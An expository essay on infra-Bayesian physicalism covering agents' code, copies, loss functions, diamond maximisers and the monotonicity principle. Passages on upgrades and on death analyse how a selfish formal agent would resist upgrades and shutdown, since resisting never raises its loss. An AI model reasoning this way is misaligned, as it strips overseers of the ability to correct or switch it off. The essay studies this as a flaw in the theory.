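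The choice of version could matter. For example, suppose a predictor puts $1,000 in a closed box if one particular program, G₁, would leave behind an open box containing $1. When G₁ plays, it should leave the $1 and take the $1,000. A differently written agent, G₂, may treat the contents of the closed box as settled, take both boxes and get $1,001. But designers can't use this to choose a version in advance, because another predictor could base its decision on G₂ instead.

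### People who do not know their code

Kosoy argues that the theory can apply to people even though nobody knows the source code of their own brain. If the theory is read as advice, a person should follow a certain procedure, which can get its own code by quining. The person in effect runs a physicalist agent inside themselves, with their own prior and goals. If the theory is read as description, it is a way to score how well an agent pursues a goal, and only whoever calculates the score needs to know the agent's code.

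The second answer seems right. The first works for impersonal goals but is less convincing for selfish ones. If Alice follows the procedure, quining gives her the procedure's code, but "my happiness" should refer to her brain's code. She would have to put her brain's code into the loss function herself, but she doesn't know it. Kosoy and Appel originally listed uncertainty about source code as a possible extension of the theory, and Kosoy later thought quining might make it unnecessary. People with selfish goals are a reason to think the extension is still needed.

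An agent might also learn its code from its own behaviour. Chandra and colleagues built a program, called a gauguine, that starts without knowing its code and is repeatedly asked to guess it. Its first guesses are almost certainly wrong, but it finds patterns in them and eventually infers the program that produced them. This would be much harder for a brain. An agent also can't tell from behaviour alone which of two programs it is running if both always do the same thing.

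### Two programs with the same behaviour

Suppose an engineer rewrites G in another programming language as G′, which gives the same output as G on every input. The two programs have separate entries in Γ. Whether the agent counts G′ as itself depends on whether its hypotheses connect the two programs' outputs.

The difference matters when the agent meets G′ in a game where each can cooperate or defect. The agent's loss is 1 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 3 if only the agent cooperates and 0 if only the agent defects. If G and G′ give the same output under every hypothesis, cooperating leads to a loss of 1 and defecting to a loss of 2, so the agent cooperates. If the agent is totally uncertain about G′, the worst case is 3 for cooperating and 2 for defecting, so the agent defects, and G′ defects too by the same reasoning.

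G′ therefore counts as the agent for practical purposes when the agent knows that G′ and G are equivalent. No general method can determine whether two arbitrary programs always behave alike, so an agent will sometimes fail to recognise an equivalent program. The sources don't address how quickly a realistic agent would discover such equivalences, or how it should treat a program that behaves like G in 99 per cent of cases.

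### Upgrades and successors

Learning doesn't change G, because G takes the whole history as input and can respond differently as the history grows. For a neural network that keeps training after its release, G would have to be the complete system, including the training procedure, not just the network's weights at one time.

On AXRP, Kosoy treats editing the code, by contrast, as a special case of being destroyed, in which one program stops and something else exists afterwards. The fair definition makes this more precise. Suppose an agent installs a patch that changes its behaviour in a few rare situations. As long as the patched program does what G would have done, and the agent's hypotheses reflect this, running it also computes G. The first time it does something else, its memory contains an action that G would not have taken, so every later history fails the first test, even if the patched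 program always acts as G would from then on.

An agent with an impersonal goal can evaluate a patch to its own source code like any other action, by which valuable programs will run if it installs the patch. A selfish agent may resist an upgrade that would make it more capable, because the patched program's later experiences don't count as its own. A designer could write a loss function that also counts the experiences of approved later versions, but would then have to say which changes are acceptable.

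Building a successor raises the same question about goals, and also one about trust, because the agent can't work out everything a more intelligent successor will do. Infra-Bayesianism lets the agent have Knightian uncertainty about what it can't predict and guard against the worst case. When Filan asked about self-improvement, Kosoy replied that researchers can begin to study it without physicalism, by giving an infra-Bayesian agent a computer on which to run experiments. Physicalism becomes important when the problem involves the prior, for example when the agent has to consider how it came to exist. This division of the work seems sensible, but neither Kosoy and Appel nor Ogren proves any result about when a physicalist agent should hand control to a successor. An agent that always guards against the worst case may refuse a successor that would have served its goals well.

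## Loss functions for selfish agents, hidden states, gliders and diamonds

Most goals are easiest to state as a score for a complete history, such as a whole life or everything that happens in a simulated world. Kosoy and Appel give four recipes for turning such a score into a loss on pairs (y, α). Each recipe finds the partial histories that the universe has computed, assigns each one the loss of its worst continuation, and returns the lowest of these losses. Taking the lowest ensures that the loss never rises when physics fixes more facts, as the 2021 theory requires. The recipes differ in which programs the universe has to run before a history counts as computed.

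### A selfish agent

A selfish agent starts with an ordinary Cartesian loss L(d), which assigns a number to every destiny d. Let e be a history followed by one more action. Kosoy and Appel count e as experienced if the history passes the two tests for a real memory, and if G responds to it with that action in every member of α. If X is the set of experienced histories, their Definition 3.1 is:

L_phys(y, α) = min_{e ∈ X} max_{d ⊒ e} L(d)

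Here d ⊒ e means that the destiny d begins with the history e. For each experienced history, we find the highest loss among the destinies that continue it. The agent's loss is the lowest of these numbers.

For example, suppose an agent acts, sees one observation and acts again. Its possible actions are a and b, and its possible observations are r and g. The losses are 0.1 for the destiny ara, 0.4 for arb, 0.7 for aga and 0.9 for agb. The agent's code always plays a. Γ covers five programs, one for the agent's first action and one for its second action after each of ar, ag, br and bg, so it has 2^5 = 32 members.

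| What happens | Members of α | Experienced histories, with worst losses | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy sees r | 8 | a (0.9), ara (0.1) | 0.1 |
| One copy sees g | 8 | a (0.9), aga (0.7) | 0.7 |
| The agent dies after its first action | 16 | a (0.9) | 0.9 |
| One copy sees r and another sees g | 4 | a (0.9), ara (0.1), aga (0.7) | 0.1 |
| Nobody ever runs the agent | 32 | none | undefined |

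The first action on its own always scores 0.9, because agb is one of its continuations. An agent that survives to observe r and act again has also experienced ara, which is already complete and scores 0.1.

The loss of 0.9 for an early death comes from a life that this agent would never have led, since it always plays a. Kosoy and Appel could have restricted the definition to continuations in which the agent follows its own code, which would make the loss 0.7. Under their actual definition, the loss doesn't depend on what the agent would have done if it had lived longer.

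The last row needs a convention, because an empty set has no lowest member. The natural choice is to treat the empty history as always experienced. The loss of never existing then equals the highest loss among all destinies, including the four that begin with b. If one of those four has a loss of 1, never existing is slightly worse than dying after one action.

### The best-off copy

Every earlier part of an experienced history is also experienced, so the experienced histories form a tree. Kosoy and Appel interpret separate branches as different copies of the agent, and the copy with the lowest loss determines the loss of the whole tree. If one copy sees r and has a loss of 0.1, and another sees g and has a loss of 0.7, the tree's loss is 0.1. It would still be 0.1 if the second copy's loss were 0.99.

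In the discussion after publication, Kosoy said that a loss function could instead add up contributions from different programs, but that the minimum seemed less extreme. For example, if each completed life counted as a gain of one minus its loss, the two copies would have a total gain of 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2, and the agent would want both. The 2021 theory doesn't allow an average, because adding the copy that sees g would raise the loss from 0.1 to 0.4. According to a footnote in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, the 2025 version allows many kinds of loss function for a selfish agent with several copies.

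If there is only one copy and it lives through a full destiny d, Definition 3.1 gives the ordinary Cartesian loss L(d), as it should. The experienced histories are then d and its earlier parts. The complete history scores L(d), and each earlier part scores at least L(d) because d is one of its continuations, so the lowest score is L(d).

The physicalist and Cartesian losses of a policy match because of this fact. Kosoy and Appel extend this result to agents with a computer, provided that the programs on it aren't entangled with the agent's choices. An agent that simulates itself should expect to experience the simulation, and a Cartesian loss can't represent that.

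A predictor can also make the two losses disagree. Suppose the real agent sees g, but a predictor has already run its code on r to find out what it would do. Both ara and aga then count as experienced, so the agent's loss is 0.1, although the life it leads outside the predictor's computer has a Cartesian loss of 0.7. Kosoy and Appel call this an artefact and suggest two ways to deal with it:

- **Interrupted simulations.** If the predictor stops its simulation early, the simulated copy gets the loss of its worst continuation and is probably no longer the best-off. This fails if every life that begins with r is better than the agent's real one.
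- **A different goal.** Designers could write a loss function that counts only copies in the "baseline reality". They would have to define baseline reality in terms of computations, since the loss function can't refer to anything else.

### States the agent cannot see

Definition 3.2 adds a set S of hidden states to handle goals about things the agent can't observe, such as another person's suffering (Kosoy's example on AXRP). The programmer supplies an observation rule E, which determines what the agent sees in each state, and a transition program T. T takes the current state s, the agent's action a and an input b, and outputs the next state. The input b stands for everything the programmer's model leaves to nature.

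A history now records states and nature's inputs as well as actions and observations. It is admissible if it meets three conditions:

- Its actions and observations form an experienced history.
- Each observation is the one that E gives for the accompanying state.
- Wherever the history moves from a state s to a state s′, T(s, a, b) = s′ in every member of α.

If Z is the set of admissible histories, the formula is the same as before, with Z in place of X:

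L_s-phys(y, α) = min_{e ∈ Z} max_{d ⊒ e} L(d)

The condition on T adds the transition program to the computations that the universe must realise. The universe must compute how the hidden state changes, as well as run the agent's code on the right observations.

Suppose an agent controls a drug pump for a patient in a sealed room, and its display looks the same whatever happens. The loss is 0 if the patient ends up well and 1 if the patient ends up ill. If the agent gives the drug and physics fixes that T(ill, drug, b) = well, then a history ending in recovery is admissible and the loss is 0. If nothing physical depends on T, no admissible history reaches the recovery. The worst continuation leaves the patient ill, so the loss is 1.

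The definition should work this way, but the example is too simple for it. T has so few possible inputs that the agent will know all of its outputs, and a physicalist agent has to count anything it is certain of as manifest. This includes the fact that a well patient who gets no drug stays well. No transition leads to the first state in a history, so that state only has to match the first observation, and both "well" and "ill" match the display. A history in which the patient was never ill is therefore admissible, and taking the minimum selects that history, which gives the agent a loss of 0 without touching the pump.

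Uncertainty about T wouldn't fully solve this, because a healthy patient in another hospital could realise the same transition. The formula also allows a history to combine transitions that the universe computed in different places. The states have to be detailed enough that the universe is unlikely to compute their transitions unless this patient goes through them. "Ill" and "well" are not detailed enough, but a description of the patient's whole body might be.

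The first condition is odd for goals that concern someone else, because it makes the patient's recovery count only while the agent is running. The agent's part of the history has to be experienced, so if the agent gives the final dose and then switches itself off, it gets the loss of the worst continuation, in which the drug fails.

Kosoy and Appel mention a variant in which T takes only s and b as inputs, so the model no longer explicitly includes the agent. The agent can still influence the patient, because its hypotheses link its choices to which transitions the universe computes. A programmer using this variant could also drop the requirement that the agent experience the history, so the recovery would count even if the agent didn't survive to see it.

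### Gliders

The third recipe leaves the agent out. Its standard example is John Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton on an infinite square grid where each cell is live or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears every four steps, shifted one cell diagonally. Suppose an agent wants as many gliders as possible.

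For each number of steps t, a program T_t takes the states of a square block of cells and outputs the state of the central cell t steps later. Influence spreads by at most one cell per step, so T_1 needs a block of 3 × 3 = 9 cells and T_4 needs one of 9 × 9 = 81.

A partial history is now a chunk of spacetime. It consists of a finite set C of cells at particular times, and a function h that makes each of them live or dead. Definition 3.3 admits a chunk if it meets two conditions:

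- **Closure.** If C contains a cell at some time, it also contains every earlier cell that could have affected it.
- **Computation.** For every cell in C and every earlier time, the program T_t, applied to the relevant earlier block, outputs the state that h gives the cell. This holds in every member of α.

The loss is then:

L_c-phys(y, α) = min_{(C, h) ∈ Z} max_{d ⊒ h} L(d)

Z is the set of admissible chunks, and d is any complete history of the grid that agrees with h on C. The empty chunk is always admissible, so this definition doesn't need a convention for a universe that computes nothing relevant.

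Suppose a chunk contains a glider in a block of nine cells at time 4. Closure requires it to include the surrounding block of 25 cells at time 3, 49 at time 2, 81 at time 1 and 121 at time 0, for a total of 285. Comparing each cell with every earlier time gives 290 conditions, some of them identical, on the outputs of the programs. Because of closure, an admissible chunk can't contain a glider without the whole process that produced it, back to time 0.

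The pattern at time 0 has no past, so neither condition restricts it. Kosoy and Appel describe the initial conditions as the only thing that nature controls here. A chunk of a million gliders at time 0 is therefore admissible in every universe, and a sensible loss function should count only gliders that appear later. For example, the loss could be 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of gliders at time 4. A promising pattern at time 0 doesn't lower the loss by itself, because the continuations don't have to obey the rules of the game, and in the worst continuation the gliders vanish.

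Under a literal reading of Definition 3.3, an agent that was supposed to want as many gliders as possible would be satisfied with one. Kosoy and Appel don't discuss this consequence. The programs T_t take patterns as input, not positions on the grid, so if the universe has computed one chunk containing a glider, the same chunk moved a thousand cells to the left also meets both conditions. So does a larger chunk made of both, since C doesn't have to be connected. By adding more copies we can make n as large as we like, and the loss falls towards 0.

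One repair is to allow only chunks that form the complete past of a single cell. The past of a cell at time 10 includes a 13 × 13 block at time 4 and a 21 × 21 block at time 0. Several gliders in the block at time 4 would then count only if physics fixed the output of T_10 on a 441-cell starting pattern that produces all of them. Copying one small simulation wouldn't achieve this. Gliders from separate simulations would also no longer be added together, so only the best simulation would count, as with the best-off copy of a selfish agent.

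The definition also depends on what the agent knows about the game. T_1 has only 2^9 = 512 inputs, so the agent can easily learn all of its outputs. These determine the output of every longer run. If the agent discards every y in which the long runs contradict the short ones, the outputs of all the runs become manifest. Every lawful history is then admissible, whether or not anyone has simulated it. The agent therefore has to remain uncertain about long runs even though they follow from rules it knows.

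### Choosing a theory of diamonds

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, asks for a formula for an agent that would make as much diamond as possible if it ran on an impossibly large computer. He chose diamond because it seems to have a precise physical definition, so the problem avoids some of the difficulty of specifying human values. The essay *Ontology identification* defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. This definition is slightly too broad, because it also counts the central atom in a molecule of neopentane, which is a gas.

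The pair (y, α) contains no atoms, so the programmer defines diamonds using a chosen theory of physics, which takes the place of the Game of Life. Programs simulate how the theory's states change over time, and a separate function measures the amount of diamond in each history. Kosoy and Appel expect the method of Definition 3.3 to work here too, with nature's inputs filling in whatever the theory leaves unspecified. The problem of copied chunks would also arise for any theory whose laws are the same everywhere.

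The choice of theory affects only the agent's goal, which is an advantage over building the theory into its beliefs. *Ontology identification* describes an agent, AIXI-atomic, that can consider only universes made of classical atoms. When it sees the results of quantum experiments, it concludes that it lives in a classical universe containing an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and controls its webcam. It then tries to increase the amount of diamond outside that computer. A physicalist agent with a classical definition of diamond can still believe in quantum mechanics, although it may conclude that the stones we call diamonds don't meet its definition.

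A classical definition would identify diamond by its large-scale physical and chemical properties, while a definition from nonrelativistic quantum mechanics would use its molecular structure. Kosoy and Appel compare the choice between them to Twin Earth, Hilary Putnam's imaginary planet where a substance that looks and tastes like water has a different chemical formula. If a possible universe contained a clear, very hard crystal made of another substance, the classical definition might count it as diamond, but the quantum definition would not. Someone who wants diamonds for cutting tools has reason to prefer the classical definition, while someone who wants them for their atomic structure has reason to prefer the quantum one.

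Two reasonable definitions of diamond can also disagree about our own universe. Carbon-14 forms the same kind of bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. The two are identical in a theory of chemistry without neutrons, but in a nuclear theory the programmer has to decide whether carbon-14 counts. The choice matters little if the goal is only to make diamonds, so the programmer can pick either definition.

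Stochastic theories are harder to accommodate, and Kosoy and Appel left them as an open problem. Definitions 3.2 and 3.3 both depend on whether a transition program outputs the next state, but a stochastic theory allows several next states with different probabilities. Suppose a process makes a diamond one time in a thousand. If the program outputs the probability, its output is 0.001 whether or not the process succeeds, so a loss based on that output is the same in both cases.

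The programmer could instead treat the result of each random event as one of nature's inputs. The program would then have a definite output, and the agent's hypotheses would supply the probabilities. This may be adequate when only one result occurs. But if both occur, as can happen when a physicalist agent makes a quantum measurement, taking the minimum counts only the result with the lower loss, however unlikely it was. Kosoy and Appel listed the extension to stochastic theories among the problems whose solutions were mostly clear but not yet formalised.

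### A theory of people

Kosoy and Appel suggest that human preferences are similar to a diamond maximiser's. Most of what we value involves people and their relationships, so our brains may contain an implicit "theory of people" that plays the same role as the theory of physics used to define "diamond". A formal loss function would then depend on whether the universe realises the histories that this theory describes as good.

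The idea has some psychological support. *Ontology identification* argues that human desires evolved together with particular mental representations, including one of other people that works by empathy. Picturing a cloud of atoms doesn't trigger those desires as picturing a person would, even if the atoms make up a person. This could explain why some people feel that life would be meaningless if everything were made of atoms. We would expect this reaction if human values applied to the states of a theory of people and had no direct connection to physics.

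But the theory in our heads is probably too coarse for these definitions. Alice may be able to predict that her friend will laugh at a joke, but not the exact sound of the laugh or what her friend will feel. If the transition program outputs only "she laughs", a reliable prediction in Alice's head is enough to determine that output, and the loss function would count the friend as having laughed.

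A more detailed theory could avoid this by describing the friend's brain, but Alice doesn't use that theory. Someone would have to decide which brain processes matter and how to extend her concern for people to them. *Ontology identification* uses chimpanzees to show how much the choice of theory can matter. If "person" is a basic category, it may be unclear whether a chimpanzee is one. A theory based on parts of the brain requires an answer, because chimpanzees have some of the relevant parts and abilities but smaller frontal cortexes and no recursive language. The choice of theory therefore determines how much the agent cares about chimpanzees.

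*Ontology identification* treats this as the same kind of question as whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. The two have the same structure, but a programmer can settle the carbon-14 question by choosing either definition of diamond, because the programmer decides what the agent should make. If the agent is supposed to share Alice's values, a theory that excludes chimpanzees may be wrong about what she cares about, and she may not know until she has thought about it. The diamond recipe has no step for finding out which theory she would accept.

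The suggestion also covers only most of what people value. Someone may want a forest to survive even if nobody ever visits it, and Kosoy's examples on AXRP include trees as well as happy people. A programmer could add a theory of forests, but would then have to decide how to combine the two scores. If the loss were the lower of the two, a thriving forest could keep the loss low however many people were miserable. A weighted sum avoids this, but the programmer would have to get the weights from outside the theory of people.

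## The monotonicity principle and its consequences

Kosoy and Appel's recipes all take the lowest loss because in the 2021 theory the loss can't rise when more facts about computations become manifest. They call this constraint the monotonicity principle. Roughly, the agent can prefer that the universe run another program, or be indifferent, but it can't prefer that the program not run. On AXRP, Kosoy called the principle the weirdest and most controversial part of the framework.

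The monotonicity principle follows from a technical property of the 2021 bridge transform and the agent's worst-case decision rule. It didn't start as a claim about what is worth wanting.

### What a closer look might reveal

The 2021 transform can establish that the universe runs a program, but never that it doesn't. This is because a contribution that passes the swapping condition still passes when the set α in some of its triples is replaced with a smaller set that still contains y. Every swap then deletes at least as much weight as before, because fewer values of s(y) fall inside α. The remaining weight forms a contribution below one that the hypothesis already allowed, and an ultracontribution contains everything below its members. This is Proposition 2.4: if the transform allows some set of manifest facts, it also allows any larger set of facts that is true in the same y.

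Kosoy and Appel wanted this property because any hypothesis might be a coarse description of something more detailed. For example, an agent that models only the outside of a sealed metal box finds nothing that depends on a certain program, but a finer model might include a chip inside the box that is running it. If the agent had concluded from the coarse model that the program wasn't running, the finer model would contradict it. Under the 2021 transform, the coarse model leaves open whether the program is running, which the finer model then settles. The loss the agent computes from a coarse model is therefore an upper limit on the loss it would compute from any consistent finer model.

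The agent can also never stop looking. Kosoy's example on AXRP is that a physicalist agent can't rule out that something smaller than quantum fields encodes a lot of suffering people.

Combined with worst-case reasoning, this makes it useless to dislike a program. If running the program is bad, then the worst case is that it runs, and the agent can never exclude that case. Proposition 3.1 gives the general result. For any loss function L, define

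L_max(y, α) = max { L(y, α′) : y ∈ α′ and α′ ⊆ α }

L_max is the highest loss that could result if the facts in α, and perhaps others, were manifest. It always obeys the monotonicity principle, and it gives every belief produced by the 2021 transform the same score as L does.

L and L_max give the same score. L_max is never lower than L, so it can't give a lower score. Conversely, we can take the contribution with the highest expected L_max and move the weight on each pair (y, α) to the pair (y, α′) where L reaches the maximum. This only makes more facts manifest, so by Proposition 2.4 the new contribution also belongs to the belief. Its expected L equals the old contribution's expected L_max, so the score under L is at least as high.

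A programmer can therefore write a loss function that violates the principle, but the agent will behave as if the loss function were L_max. Kosoy and Appel conclude that we might as well require loss functions to be monotone.

### Wanting a program not to run

The lamp example from the first section, where the upper probability that the program was unrealised was 0.4, shows the effect on a single preference. Suppose one agent has a loss of 0 if the program runs and 1 if it doesn't, and another agent has the opposite losses. Their scores for three versions of the lamp are:

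| How the lamp depends on the program | Agent that wants it to run | Agent that wants it not to run |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 | 1 |
| Partly, as in the first section | 0.4 | 1 |
| Completely | 0 | 1 |

The first agent has a reason to connect the lamp to the program. The second agent's loss is 1 whatever physics is like, so it has no reason to do anything, including cutting the wire.

When an agent also has other goals, a dislike of this kind can be harmful rather than merely ineffective. Suppose an agent in Kosoy's example of the red and green rooms enjoys red rooms and hates green ones, and its programmer specifies the losses in the middle column of the table below. The last column gives the losses the agent acts on.

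| Programs running | L | L_max |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 1 |
| Only red | 0 | 0.6 |
| Only green | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A builder offers to make both rooms or neither. Under L, the agent should choose neither, since that gives a loss of 0.5 and building both gives 0.6. But if nobody builds anything, the agent can't rule out that some unseen part of the universe is already running it in a green room, so it assigns "neither" a loss of 1 and chooses both. L_max depends only on whether there is a red room, and it equals the loss that L would give if a green room existed in every case. In this example, at least, the agent acts as though the green room it wants to avoid already exists and can't be prevented.

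For a loss function that respects the principle, the four possibilities have to satisfy these inequalities:

L(neither) ≥ L(only red) ≥ L(both)

L(neither) ≥ L(only green) ≥ L(both)

Having neither room must be the worst case, or tied for it, and having both must be the best. The principle doesn't rank the two cases with only one room, so the agent can still strongly prefer red to green. This version ignores entangled facts, such as "the agent lifts the same arm in both rooms". When those are included, the 32 numbers must satisfy 48 basic inequalities, 12 for each y. Each inequality compares a set α with the set left after removing one member.

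### Death, copies and empty worlds

When a selfish agent dies, the universe stops computing new histories for it, so death is its worst possible outcome, or tied for the worst, if we hold fixed what its code would do. Kosoy and Appel's Definition 3.1 gives an agent that dies early the loss of the worst life it might have gone on to lead. They describe this definition as somewhat arbitrary, but any other definition of a selfish loss in the 2021 theory would also have to make death the worst outcome or tied for the worst.

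Kosoy and Appel note that this makes it harder to get a selfish agent to shut down. In fact, an agent whose loss depends only on what it observes never does worse by its own standards if it resists shutdown, even if resistance has a one per cent chance of success and its operators will make its remaining time unpleasant. If it lets them switch it off, Definition 3.1 gives it the loss of the worst continuation. If it resists, anything that happens to it afterwards is a continuation, so its loss can't be higher.

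An agent with an impersonal goal doesn't have this problem directly. If it wants gliders to exist and someone else will keep making them, it has no objection to being switched off. But it has to rank the destruction of everything it cares about, which is its equivalent of death, as the worst outcome.

Extra copies can't do any harm either. A selfish agent never objects to someone running another copy of it, however badly the copy is treated, and the same is true for copies of whatever part of the world an unselfish agent values. In the discussion after publication, Kosoy concludes that the total destruction of the universe is always the worst possible outcome, and that creating an additional world with no causal connection to ours can never be bad on balance.

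These results conflict with what most people think. On AXRP, Filan gives the example of two programs, one a man enjoying his life and the other an unfortunate person who wishes they didn't exist. A monotone loss function can give more weight to the first program, but it can't assign a lower loss to a universe for leaving the second one out, as nearly everyone would. People also refuse treatment that would prolong a painful illness, and some decide against having a child who would live briefly and in pain. The view dates back at least to David Hume's 1777 remark that misfortune can make life "worse even than annihilation", which Martin, Everitt and Hutter quote in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

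A reader asked how the framework could model humans, since people can easily imagine outcomes worse than death. Kosoy's short answer was "I don't know". A year later, Kosoy still considered the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the formalism, and said that every known solution required accepting some strange philosophical claim.

### How AIXI values death

AIXI also has a built-in attitude to death, even though it is a Cartesian agent and so has no bridge transform. This attitude comes from another gap in what its hypotheses predict.

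Some of the programs that AIXI uses as hypotheses stop producing output. No algorithm can pick these out in advance, so AIXI has to keep them, and its probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than one. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies, meaning that it receives no more observations and takes no more actions. They prove that a reward-maximising agent treats death exactly like entering a state where it receives a reward of 0 forever. The reward is 0 because missing probability adds nothing to the sum that gives the expected reward, not because anyone chose that value.

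Whether the agent seeks or avoids death therefore depends on the range of its rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1, death is the worst possible outcome, and an agent that knows its environment avoids any action that would certainly kill it. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, the range becomes −1 to 0 and death becomes the best outcome. An agent that could have had 0.5 per step now gets −0.5, so it takes a fatal action instead if one is available. This result was surprising because adding a constant to every reward normally doesn't change a reinforcement learner's behavior.

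Martin and colleagues suggest giving an agent negative rewards so that it would destroy itself once it became competent enough to find a way, before it could improve itself to a dangerous level. They admit that a suicidal agent would pose its own risks and that giving it a safe way to destroy itself would be hard.

Another interpretation of the missing probability brings AIXI much closer to the physicalist agent. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend AIXI to agents that pursue goals other than reward. They must therefore assign a value to a history when a hypothesis predicts only its beginning. The missing probability could mean that the agent dies, or that the hypothesis makes no prediction about what comes next. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match the real chance of death.

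On the second reading, the agent has a set of probability distributions, one for each way of dividing the missing probability among the possible continuations. Wyeth and Hutter evaluate this set with the Choquet integral, which generalises expected value to non-additive probabilities. For these hypotheses, the integral equals the lowest expected utility of any distribution in the set. They also show that this is equivalent to giving every unfinished history the utility of its worst continuation. Kosoy and Appel's selfish loss treats an early death the same way, although this treatment was derived separately in the two theories.

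One of Wyeth and Hutter's examples shows that the two readings can favour different actions. At each step the agent chooses action 1, for a reward of 1, or action 2, for a reward of 2. Action 2 has a one-half chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The reward at step t is weighted by 2^−t. Always taking action 1 earns a total of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. If the ending is read as death, always taking action 2 has an expected total of only 2/3, so the agent should prefer action 1.

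If the ending is instead a gap in the agent's knowledge, the agent assumes the worst continuation. Rewards in this example are never lower than 1, so the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step. This adds 2/3 to the value of always taking action 2, bringing it to 4/3. The pessimistic agent takes the risk because even its worst case includes these rewards, while the agent that believes in death expects none after the ending.

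If 0 is a possible reward and none are negative, the worst continuation gives zero reward, and the two readings agree. Wyeth and Hutter recover AIXI's usual value function in this way. With negative rewards, the readings disagree again, this time because the first makes death attractive. The pessimistic reading avoids this problem because the agent compares complete probability distributions. Subtracting 1 from every reward lowers the value of all its options by the same amount, so its choices don't change. But the agent also can't rank death above its worst possible life, whatever rewards the designer picks.

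A Cartesian designer can therefore choose how an agent values death. Wyeth and Hutter's most general agents assign a utility directly to each history that ends, so a designer could rank a quick death above a long illness. Under mild conditions, an algorithm can approximate their pessimistic value function from below, but it generally can't do this for an agent that believes in death if some rewards are negative. They also warn that treating the missing probability as ignorance doesn't in itself justify being pessimistic about it. The warning also applies to the 2021 physicalist theory, whose agents can't assign death a value of their own. A programmer can write such a value into L, but the agent will still act on L_max.

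### Four ways to respond

Kosoy and Appel admit that preferences which violate the principle seem coherent, and that they aren't sure what to make of this. They list four possibilities, roughly from most to least plausible.

On one view, a perfect physicalist would obey the monotonicity principle, but humans aren't perfect physicalists. Our ancestors didn't need to be, and people took many centuries to stop thinking of human minds as metaphysically special. If so, we need a theory of Cartesian agents who live in a physicalist universe. Such an agent might add to its physics a "theory of epiphenomena", which would predict, for instance, which of several copies it will find itself to be.

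This works well for some puzzles about copies. Suppose Alice learns that someone will make two copies of her, and that one will live in comfort and the other in a cell. She'll probably worry about waking up in the cell. A physicalist agent wouldn't worry about this, because there is no further fact about which copy it will be, and its best-off copy determines its loss. Perhaps Alice's fear comes from thinking her own viewpoint is special.

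But her viewpoint is irrelevant to Filan's unfortunate person, because someone who thinks it would be better if a stranger's miserable life had never happened is judging the universe from outside, as a physicalist should. The response also creates a problem for alignment. If human values aren't a physicalist's values, a physicalist loss function can't describe them exactly. That would undermine one of the theory's intended advantages, that the AI and the user can have the same loss function.

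One commenter offered an evolutionary version of the same idea. Our ancestors had to avoid certain disasters almost no matter what, so natural selection gave them an intense aversion to some kinds of suffering. As a side effect, the aversion can become strong enough to outweigh the wish to exist. On this view, evolution with unlimited computing power wouldn't have produced creatures that ever prefer not to exist. This may explain where the preference came from, but many values that people endorse on reflection have equally accidental origins.

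The next possibility is that something is wrong with the formalism. Kosoy and Appel mention a simple repair, which is to keep only the contributions that make as few facts manifest as possible, along with their mixtures. They rejected it because it breaks the relation between coarse and fine models. In the sealed-box example, the agent would conclude from outside the box that the program isn't running, then look inside and find that it is. If it wanted the program not to run, its expected loss would jump from 0 to 1, so the first figure would not have been a valid upper bound on its loss. Kosoy and Appel expected this to damage the agent's ability to learn in some way, but didn't prove it.

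This response now looks better than the one they ranked above it. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Ogren's 2025 revision, starts from much the same repair and gets a physicalist theory without the monotonicity principle. If that theory holds up, perfect physicalists don't have to obey the principle, and the first response loses its main premise. A critic of infra-Bayesianism has argued that, given some extra assumptions, the principle follows from worst-case reasoning even without physicalism. But Ogren's agents still reason from the worst case, so within the physicalist theory the principle seems to come mostly from the choice of bridge transform.

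Kosoy and Appel's third suggestion is that no agent can be sure what death is like. Every death is the agent's first, and a broad prior assigns some probability to experiences afterwards. That possibility makes death look better than the worst case. Someone who seems to prefer death to pain might then be a monotone agent whose prior is biased against death being the end of experience.

For example, suppose a life of constant pain has a loss of 0.95, and the worst possible life has a loss of 1, so that real death also has a loss of 1. If the agent assigns a probability of 0.1 to an afterlife with a loss of 0.3, the expected loss of dying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.93, and it chooses to die. If it assigns the afterlife a probability of 0.05, the expected loss of dying is 0.965, and it chooses the life of pain.

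The arithmetic of this explanation works, but it gets the psychology backwards by implying that people become less willing to die the more certain they are that death is the end. Many people who ask for help to die want it because they expect to feel nothing afterwards. The unselfish version is even odder, since a person who wants to spare a stranger a miserable life would have to believe that preventing the life leads to something other than its absence.

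The premise that an agent can't learn from its own death is better supported, and Martin and colleagues prove a version of it for AIXI. If two environments are identical except that one kills the agent with probability 0.1 at each step, then each step the agent survives is evidence for the safe environment, and only its death could be evidence for the dangerous one. After 20 steps, the odds on the dangerous environment have fallen to about 12 per cent of their original value, and after 50 steps to about half a per cent. In the long run, AIXI becomes certain that it won't die on the path it is taking, however dangerous that path is. It can still believe that a different action would kill it, because if it never jumps off a cliff, for example, it gets no evidence that jumping is safe.

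This supports the third response less than it might seem to, because AIXI comes to expect that it will survive, not that something pleasant will follow its death. A physicalist agent also has more evidence to use, because it models itself as one program among many. It can watch other agents stop running, learn what causes that, and apply the same physics to its own hardware. We'd expect its belief in afterlives, and therefore its willingness to die, to shrink as it learned more.

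Finally, we could accept the principle and change our values to fit. This has some appeal if we take seriously the idea that every kind of suffering may already be happening below the level of quantum fields. Under the computationalist stance, a second run of the same program adds nothing, so if the suffering is already happening elsewhere, preventing one run achieves nothing. But someone who thinks this unlikely still has good reason to prevent the suffering in front of them, and the 2021 agent ignores that reason only because it looks at the worst case. The principle therefore comes from how the agent handles its ignorance, which is a poor basis for deciding that a life of torment is no worse than no life. Kosoy and Appel were probably right to put this option last.

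### How much an aligned AI would lose

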